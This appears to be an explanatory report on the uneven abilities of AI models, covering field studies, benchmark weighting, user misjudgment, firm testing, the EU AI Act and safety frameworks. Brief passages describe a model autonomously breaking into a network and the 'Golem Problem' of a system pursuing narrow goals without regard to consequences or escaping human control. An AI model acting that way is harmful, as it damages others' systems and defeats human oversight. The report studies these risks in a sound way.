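This is one expert's experience. He chose new tasks that showed what the model could do, and he didn't give the same tasks to the models he had described in 2025. Mollick's *What it feels like to work with Mythos* (June 2026) reports improvement "across the board on every task" with an earlier Fable model. That would make the model good enough at more tasks, but it doesn't show that the gap between its strongest and weakest abilities narrowed, because the strongest could have improved most.

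### One list of limitations, checked against later results

*Mapping the limitations of current AI systems*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several obstacles that stop AI from automating most mental work, and evidence that would show progress on them. The list is based on interviews with experts. The institute mostly chose experts who think that scaling up language models could be enough, so they were already inclined to think that AI will overcome these obstacles. When the institute wrote, people still had the advantage on tasks longer than a few hours.

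| Limitation | Progress would include | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Work that is hard to check | Officially judged wins in contests such as essay prizes | METR staff found no AI-designed evaluation useful |
| Long tasks | Longer tasks on METR's tests | Mythos completes half of 16-hour tasks |
| Messy working conditions | Better results in field tests | The best models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements |
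| Confident errors | Fewer errors on reliability tests | GPT-6 Astra mistook its own faulty set-up for a finding |
| Original insight | More AI hypotheses confirmed, papers in top journals | AI has proved major open theorems, but agents reached 15% of a human method's gain in machine learning |

The institute also lists learning on the job. Some of its experts thought models would need to keep learning after release before they could automate most mental work.

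Models have improved most clearly on long software tasks and mathematical proofs, which computers can check. Most of the experts had called models' lack of original insight a major shortcoming, but in mathematics that judgment is out of date. The progress on checkable tasks supports Toner's point about checking more strongly than her other points, which few of these tests examine. None of the tests required a model to manage a long relationship with a supplier or repair laboratory equipment.

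### What future models could show

Epoch AI could test whether models become good enough by continuing to use all its original tasks, including those that models have mastered. If the best models meet its standard for employees on nearly all of these tasks within two or three more generations, the weak spots in that kind of work will have faded. If they stay near 65% while their scores on general benchmarks keep rising, that will be strong evidence for Toner's view.

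To measure the gap, testers would need to give the same people and successive models both checkable tasks and tasks that depend on judgment. If Toner is right, models will pull further ahead of people on the checkable tasks. Equal gains on both kinds of task would be evidence against her view, especially if developers hadn't found a new way to score judgment during training. If they had, equal gains would support her explanation of the gap but not her expectation that it will last.

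To support the self-correction argument, an AI system would have to identify a weakness that no person had pointed out, design a test for it that human researchers accept, and train a successor that passes a new version of that test. If agents became much better at research whose results can be checked, but METR's staff kept rejecting the evaluations they designed, the argument would look considerably weaker.

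None of these scores measure how well people can predict what a model will do, so that needs a separate experiment. Before each new model's release, researchers could ask regular users which of a hundred varied tasks it will complete, then compare their guesses with the results. If the guesses improve from one model to the next, people are learning which tasks models can and can't do. If they don't, Mollick may be right that the remaining faults are harder to describe.

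## What uneven abilities mean for deployment

A company deploying a model has to decide which tasks to give it, which is hard when abilities are uneven because success at one task is weak evidence about the next. In a 2023 experiment that introduced the term "jagged technological frontier", Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues measured what happens when professionals misjudge which tasks a model can do well.

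### The consultants' experiment

The researchers divided 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group between two experiments. In each, some worked without AI, some used GPT-4, and some used GPT-4 after a short introduction to prompt writing.

In one experiment, consultants were given 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and writing a press release. According to the 2023 working paper, those with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks and worked 25.1% faster than those without it, and graders rated their work more than 40% higher. Consultants who scored in the lower half on a test beforehand improved by 43%, and those in the upper half by 17%.

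In the other experiment, the consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but details in the notes changed the answer, and GPT-4 tended to miss them. Without AI, 84.5% of consultants got the answer right, compared with 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 plus the introduction to prompting. On average, consultants with AI did about 19 percentage points worse. Graders gave the AI users' written recommendations higher marks, even when the answer was wrong.

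The researchers picked the second task because GPT-4 was bad at it, so the 19-point drop doesn't measure how much AI harms consulting in general. The gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance, since each had only about 125 people. But it's at least a warning that training people to use a model may make them rely on it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

The study appeared in *Organization Science* in March 2026 (Harvard D3, *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust*, 2026). GPT-4 was three years old by then, and a current model would probably read the interview notes correctly. But experienced professionals accepted a plausible wrong answer to a question most of them could have answered alone, and that finding is more likely to last.

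Later field studies also found uneven effects. *From Determinism to Delegation* (2026) summarises experiments at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, in which 4,867 software developers completed 26% more tasks with an AI assistant. Less experienced developers gained most. But in a smaller trial, 16 experienced developers working on their own long-standing projects took 19% longer with the AI tools of early 2025, although they had expected to be 20% to 24% faster. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) reports an average gain of about 14% to 15% in customer support, and 34% for novices. It notes that all these studies tested tools that complete code or hold a conversation, so they provide little evidence about today's agents, which carry out long tasks alone.

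The economist's review *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* notes that experiments mostly find larger benefits for less skilled workers, but in economy-wide data the gains go to higher-skilled, better-paid people. The review's explanation is that experiments give everyone the tool, while in ordinary life people choose whether to use it, and skilled workers may be quicker to do so.

Skill at using the model may matter more than skill at the job. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, randomly assigned people to study a technical subject either with a language model or with traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who gained. People who were good at drawing out, filtering and verifying its answers gained most, while those who were bad at it gained little or did worse. Giving people concept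 maps of the subject narrowed the spread of results.

### Benchmark weights and a firm's own work

Most companies can't run an experiment with hundreds of staff before choosing a model, so they look at benchmarks. Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, models what goes wrong when they do. A benchmark gives each kind of task a certain weight in the average, and a firm's work gives the same tasks different weights. If *a* is the model's accuracy on a task, *v* the task's weight in the benchmark and *w* its share of the firm's work, then

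firm's accuracy − benchmark score = Σ (w − v) · a

The sum is negative when the firm does more than the benchmark's share of the tasks that the model is bad at. Here is an invented example with two firms and a benchmark that weights five tasks equally:

| Task | Model's accuracy | Benchmark | Surveyor | Translation agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising meetings | 99% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Translating letters | 99% | 20% | 10% | 60% |
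| Drafting contracts | 98% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Sorting expenses | 95% | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Reading floor plans | 59% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| **Average accuracy** | | **90%** | **74.5%** | **94.5%** |

Both firms see the same benchmark score of 90% before they buy. The surveyor then gets about one job in four wrong, and the translation agency about one in eighteen. If the model were 90% accurate on all five tasks, the benchmark would forecast both firms' accuracy correctly. The error in the forecast comes entirely from the unevenness, and Gans stresses that it is predictable and not just noise.

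The weights also change which improvements are worth making. Suppose a developer could either halve the errors on floor plans or remove every error on the other four tasks. Halving the floor-plan errors would add 4.1 points to the benchmark score and 12.3 points to the surveyor's accuracy. Removing the other errors would add 1.8 points to the benchmark score and only 0.9 to the surveyor's accuracy. The surveyor should therefore work out its own mix of tasks before committing to a model. Gans wants developers to publish scores for each category so that customers can apply their own weights.

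*The Benchmark Trap*, an essay on LessWrong, adds that mistakes differ in cost as well as frequency. A contract clause that the model gets wrong may cost more than a hundred clumsy summaries. Replacing *w* in the formula with each task's share of the possible losses would account for this, though few firms know those shares. The essay also says that no standard requires anyone to disclose how much a benchmark's weights differ from those of real use.

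A firm can reweight only the categories that the developer reports, and accuracy may vary within a category. If the model reads 90% of modern floor plans correctly but only 28% of old hand-drawn ones, an even mix gives the same 59%, and a surveyor who works in a historic town will get much worse results than the table suggests.

### Users who can't see the weak spots

Gans's earlier paper, *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, deals with users who know how good a model is on average but can't tell whether it does their particular task well. It compares them to people walking across a bridge. The pylons are tasks the model has mastered, and the planks between them sag more the longer they are. If spans of 2 and 8 metres alternate, the average span is 5 metres. But the 8-metre spans make up 80% of the bridge's length, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8, or 6.8 metres.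 Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can accept spans of up to 6 metres would be wrong to rely on the 5-metre average.

In the full model, tasks lie along a line and the pylons fall at random, with an average of λ per unit of length. The expected squared error in a gap of length X is X/6. The average gap is 1/λ, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/λ, so the expected error is 1/(3λ), double what the average gap would suggest. Gans sets the value of a perfect answer at 1 and subtracts the error divided by *q*, where a small *q* means that mistakes are costly or hard to check. A user who can't see the gaps should use the model only if

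q ≥ 1/(3λ)

When the model's average benefit equals the average harm from its mistakes, a user who can't see where it fails gains nothing on average by using it. By Gans's formula, a user who could see the gaps and did the doubtful tasks some other way would gain about 0.34 per task. If mistakes did twice as much harm, the first user would lose an average of 1 per task by still relying on the model, while the second would still gain about 0.18. Knowing where a model fails can therefore make a product useful when it would otherwise do more harm than good.

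In this account, better models still have the problem. Doubling the number of pylons shortens the spans to 1 and 4 metres, but the walker still spends 80% of the distance on the longer ones. Errors shrink everywhere, but the contrast stays the same. This assumes that new pylons fall in the same pattern as the old ones. Building them in the widest gaps instead would make the bridge more even, and developers do some of this when they train on known weaknesses.

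The paper also proves a limit on how fast users can learn from experience which tasks a system can do. Learning is slow when tasks vary in many ways, or when success on one task is weak evidence of success on similar ones. Both are true of language. Someone who gives up on a task after an early failure gets no further evidence about it, and may not notice when a later model can do it.

### How people generalise from one answer

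People see a few of a language model's answers and guess how well it will answer other questions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 examples of such guesses. Each participant estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered another question and could revise the estimate. The questions came from 79 benchmark tasks, including law, literature and puzzles.

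For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change anyone's view of how it would do on the other. When views did change, the changes were regular enough for a small language model to predict. By the small model's estimates, people had a 46% chance of revising their view after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one. Some of their inferences were reasonable but wrong. People who saw a correct answer to a question about consumer spending became more confident that the model they were judging, Llama 2, could do basic arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic wrong. Llama 2 also correctly tracked players swapping positions in one football puzzle but failed a nearly identical one.

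Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can therefore lead to worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, and its user learns this and gives it only arithmetic problems. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it solve a hard calculus problem, assumes it can do all mathematics, and gives it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem. The stronger model gets two-thirds of its problems right, while the weaker one gets all of them right. In Gans's formula the firm's weights are fixed, but here the user's beliefs about the model determine them.

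The researchers looked for this effect in real models by scoring eight of them on how well people's expectations matched their answers. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, for someone willing to use a model whenever success seems more likely than not. It came last for someone who requires 99% confidence, with 0.379, against 0.392 for the best, a small model called Alpaca. That reversal is weak evidence, because the gap is only about 0.01 and the expectations came from the small language model that stood in for people. At the 99% setting, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt the answers that turn out to be wrong. For all eight models, people would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right. This result seems more reliable, since it doesn't depend on which model came last. The models are all old, and a current one would make fewer mistakes for people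 to misjudge.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) found in *Human Learning about AI* that people treat a failure on something easy for humans, or a success on something hard, as strong evidence about a model's overall ability. That is sensible when judging a person, but for an uneven system it can be badly wrong in either direction. A buyer might reject a useful model because it miscounted some mugs, or trust a weak one because it passed a law exam. They found a similar error in a field experiment with an AI that gave parenting advice, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024). Some unhelpful answers resembled the answer a parent expected and others didn't. Those that didn't reduced trust and use much more, although both kinds were equally uninformative about the system's quality.

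A later experiment didn't find the expected aversion. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people an AI diagram-drawing tool that made one, three or five mistakes in ten attempts, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and win 50 cents if it succeeded.

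| Mistakes seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Expected prize at the success rate seen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

More mistakes led to lower bids. Bids averaged 23 cents after mistakes on simple diagrams and 25 cents after mistakes on complex ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study was designed to detect an effect of about five cents, so a small aversion to mistakes on simple diagrams may still exist, and participants' stated expectations did fall somewhat more after those mistakes. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people don't mind a strange pattern of failures if it is clear. People rely on calculators, for example, whose abilities are far stranger than any chatbot's. The failures in the experiment also followed a clear pattern, but the trouble with language models is that their failures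 usually don't.

The bids also fell by only 6 cents between the best and the worst version of the tool, while the expected prize fell by 20. Part of this difference may be due to caution, because participants had to write the prompts themselves and could have doubted their ability to do it.

Experience may not correct these misjudgments. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people overestimated how much time and effort AI would save on simple tasks. Using AI on only two tasks made them overestimate more and use it more on later tasks. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) found no evidence that experienced users were better at predicting which choices a model would make, though this is a different skill from predicting whether the model will succeed. Neither study followed people who used one model for one job over many months and saw the results of their mistakes,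 which is when learning seems most likely.

### Testing, restricting and checking

A firm that doesn't trust its staff's impressions can test the model on its own work. Fortune (2025) recommends using real customer queries and internal documents, or invented cases where real ones are scarce or confidential, and describes how the software company Salesforce built an internal benchmark for its own customer-management tasks. Most of the cost comes from preparing cases with known answers. To measure an accuracy of about 90% on a task to within 5 percentage points, a firm needs roughly 140 cases. For a task like reading floor plans, where accuracy is 59%, it needs about 370. Invented cases are cheaper, but the people or models that write them tend to produce typical examples, so they may leave out the unusual cases that cause trouble.

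Suppose the surveyor in the earlier example runs these tests and learns about the floor plans. The surveyor has 1,000 jobs a month, 600 of them floor plans. A person needs 20 minutes to read a plan and 4 minutes to check the model's reading. For simplicity, assume that people who read a plan from scratch always get it right.

| Policy | Staff time on floor plans | Mistakes left in 1,000 jobs |
|---|---|---|
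| Use the model for everything | 0 hours | 255 |
| Keep the model away from floor plans | 200 hours | 9 |
| Check every plan and catch 90% of mistakes | 114 hours | 34 |
| Check every plan and catch 39% of mistakes | 72 hours | 159 |

Restricting the model to the four tasks it has passed removes nearly all the mistakes, but the firm then gets no help with most of its work. Having staff check the model's output is a good compromise if they are good at catching mistakes. If they aren't, checking takes less time and looks more efficient on a timesheet, because staff don't spend 20 minutes correcting each mistake they miss.

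The 39% comes from an experiment in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026). People answered questions on which an AI model had low confidence, after seeing its two most likely answers. They adopted its suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong. A surveyor checking a floor plan would probably do better, because these questions were hard, but a sensible firm would send its staff the hard cases.

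That experiment is also relevant to handing work over to people when the model is unsure. Low confidence was a useful signal, since the model answered only 46 of the 122 low-confidence questions correctly. The handover failed because people saw the model's suggested answers and relied on them too much. This over-reliance didn't appear when the researchers instead split a question into smaller ones and had people answer those without seeing the model's answer. That method takes more of people's time, and someone has to work out how to divide each question. Handing over unsure cases also doesn't catch mistakes the model makes confidently, such as the 15-puzzle network's illegal moves.

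Staff may have reasons to check too little. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who decides whether to delegate a task and how carefully to verify the result. Overestimating the AI's success rate can lead to over-reliance, while underestimating it prevents some harm but loses some of the benefit. Even a worker who knows the true rate may delegate more than is good for the work, because checking takes the worker's effort, while much of the harm from a mistake may fall on others. Telling people how accurate the model is won't fix that. A manager could instead plant known errors and count how many the checkers find, which would also supply the figure the surveyor needs for its table.

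### After a model update

All these tests measure one version of a model. Developers replace models every few months, and a new version can do better on average but worse at a particular task, as Olmo 3 did on factual questions. A firm that relies on an online service may be unable to choose when to switch, because developers eventually withdraw old versions.

The easiest safeguard is for a firm to keep its test cases and run both the old and new versions on them. Suppose that out of 300 cases, the new version fails 20 that the old one passed, and passes 8 that the old one failed. Overall accuracy has fallen by 4 points, which could be chance if the versions had been tested on different cases. But because the cases are the same, only the 28 whose results changed matter for the comparison. If each were equally likely to change in either direction, a split at least this uneven would occur about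 4% of the time, so the firm has fairly good evidence of a decline. It can also read the 20 new failures to look for what they have in common.

A fixed test set becomes less representative as the firm's work changes, so the firm also needs to check a random sample of live results. The surveyor can check 50 jobs a week in a few hours, but a small decline would take some time to notice. If accuracy fell from 98% to 96%, the expected number of mistakes in the weekly sample would rise only from one to two.

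Staff also have to relearn the model after an update. Someone who has learned over months that it is bad at old floor plans still won't use it for them once the problem is fixed, and won't know to look for whatever the update broke.

### Whether a general-purpose model can have an operational design domain

Makers of automated vehicles define an operational design domain, the conditions in which a vehicle is designed to work. A firm can do much the same for a single product built on a language model by restricting the model to tasks it has passed. An accounts department might let a model read only typed invoices in English, up to five pages long, in pounds and for less than £5,000, and send everything else to a clerk. It could then test the model on invoices of that kind. By the rule of three, 300 invoices in a row without a mistake would put the error rate below about 1%, and 3,000 would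 put it below 0.1%, if future invoices resemble those in the test.

A program can easily check each condition in that list. Vehicle makers also rely on conditions that are easy to check, since a car can measure rain and look up the speed limit. The comparison with vehicles is weaker when the conditions concern meaning. Any manager would understand "routine customer complaints", but deciding whether a given complaint is routine requires judgment, and a model that makes this decision may misjudge the same unusual cases that it would handle badly.

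Small differences between tasks can matter even within a well-defined domain. On Humanity's First Exam, most models failed one spatial puzzle but not three versions that looked equivalent, and no description in ordinary words would have excluded the first while keeping the other three. Vehicle makers have a milder form of this problem when a network misses some pedestrians, and they drive or simulate enough miles within the domain to estimate how often that happens.

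Limiting the general-purpose model itself to such a domain would defeat its purpose, because people buy access to it so they can ask it anything. It is more like a level 5 vehicle, whose domain is unlimited by definition. A developer could publish a list of tasks with a tested success rate for each, but the list would cover a small part of what people do with the model. Usage policies, which every large developer has, aren't a substitute, because they state what users may do, regardless of how well the model does it.

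So the firm that builds a product is usually the one that can set a design domain, even though it knows less about the model than the developer does. One remedy would be for models to help set their own limits. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model could decline a task it is known to do badly and recommend a different model, or attach a warning to its answer. This would work for weaknesses testers have already found.

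### Evaluation duties in company frameworks and EU law

Regulators and safety teams want to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, but nobody can derive the answer from the model's design. Developers therefore write safety frameworks, which are policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and specify what the company will do if testing shows that a model has reached one.

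OpenAI's April 2025 framework covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. Google's framework similarly uses thresholds it calls critical capability levels. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy required a full assessment when a model had used at least four times as much effective compute as the last one assessed, or after six months of improvements from fine-tuning and better elicitation. Companies revise these documents often, and the commitments in them are largely self-imposed.

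Anthropic's rule combines the two kinds of knowledge. A company knows before training how much compute it intends to use, so it can use that figure to decide when to test, but it can only find out what the model can do by testing it. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, works the same way. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 basic arithmetic operations. Olmo 3, at about 10^24, is well below that threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will, which can be before the model exists. It may then argue that its model lacks such capabilities despite the compute used. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, taking into account factors such as its benchmark results and number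 of users.

The Act's duties for these developers have applied since August 2025. Providers of general-purpose models have to document how they tested the model and what they found, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. Open-source developers are exempt from this unless their model poses systemic risk. Providers of models with systemic risk must also

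- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model against theft and tampering.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show that they comply. Developers who follow it run lighter tests at chosen points during development and carry out a full risk assessment before release.

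A model's testers have no calculated limit to check their results against, as a lift inspector does, so their conclusions depend on how good the tests are. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, most of them researchers at the European Commission, reviewed about 110 studies of benchmarks' shortcomings and noted that benchmarks play a growing part in regulation. Test results give only a lower bound on what a model can do. A safety framework that treats a failure to find a dangerous ability as proof of its absence will be wrong most often about models whose testers made the least effort.

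The duty to describe limitations could help ordinary users more than it probably does now. The Act doesn't require developers to publish success rates for many kinds of task, but if they met the duty that way, customers could do the reweighting that Gans recommends.

### Whether uneven systems are more dangerous

Safety frameworks focus on dangerous abilities in particular fields. Morris and colleagues argue that a system's weaknesses matter too, and offer two opposing hypotheses about them.

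On one view, uneven systems are more dangerous. A model might be superhuman at coding or science but have little sense of context, and so pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences. Morris and colleagues call this the "Golem Problem", after the clay servant of Jewish legend that follows orders too literally. Such a system could cause accidents, and people could misuse its strengths. Its users may also trust it too much, because they see what it does well and assume it is equally good at everything else, as some of Dreyfuss and Raux's subjects did.

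On the other view, uneven systems are safer because they depend on people. Planning and carrying out a biological attack takes many different skills, and a system that lacks one of them needs a person to supply it. That person may refuse, make mistakes or attract attention. A system with more even abilities could carry out the whole attack alone, so Morris and colleagues want safety teams to track the general floor of a model's abilities as well as its peaks. They expect a higher floor to make new dangerous peaks more likely.

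The two hypotheses conflict less than they seem to, because they are mainly about different dangers. A system's dependence on people helps protect against it escaping human control. It offers much less protection against misuse, because an attacker will willingly supply whatever the model lacks. For example, a model that can design a pathogen but can't do laboratory work would be dangerous when combined with a laboratory expert who can't design one, although neither could do much alone.

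A model's weaknesses give more protection in some fields than in others. Cyberattacks happen entirely on computers and need fairly few kinds of skill. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the Zero Energy network without human help despite its weakness in vision, though it had a head start. In biology, the need for physical work probably still gives some protection. A single score for how uneven a model's abilities are would not show this difference, because the danger depends on whether the model is weak at the skills a particular attack requires.

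Morris and colleagues suggest that unevenness also matters for jobs. A very uneven system may mostly assist people, because they keep an advantage wherever it is weak. A system with even abilities might have little effect on employment until it becomes cheaper than a worker, and then replace many workers at once. In the surveyor's office, the people who read floor plans keep their jobs as long as the model stays at 59%. If an update raised it to 98%, the firm would have little reason to keep them for that work, and it would probably first see the improvement in its own monthly tests.

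Nobody has tested these hypotheses directly. Researchers could start by sorting the incident reports that the AI Act requires by whether a system failed at something people find easy, succeeded at something its developer thought it couldn't do, or did what it was known to do for someone who meant harm. A large share of failures at easy tasks would support the Golem view. If serious incidents became more common as models' weakest abilities improved, that would support the view that models had been kept safe by their dependence on people. In that case, researchers would have to allow for growth in the number of users.
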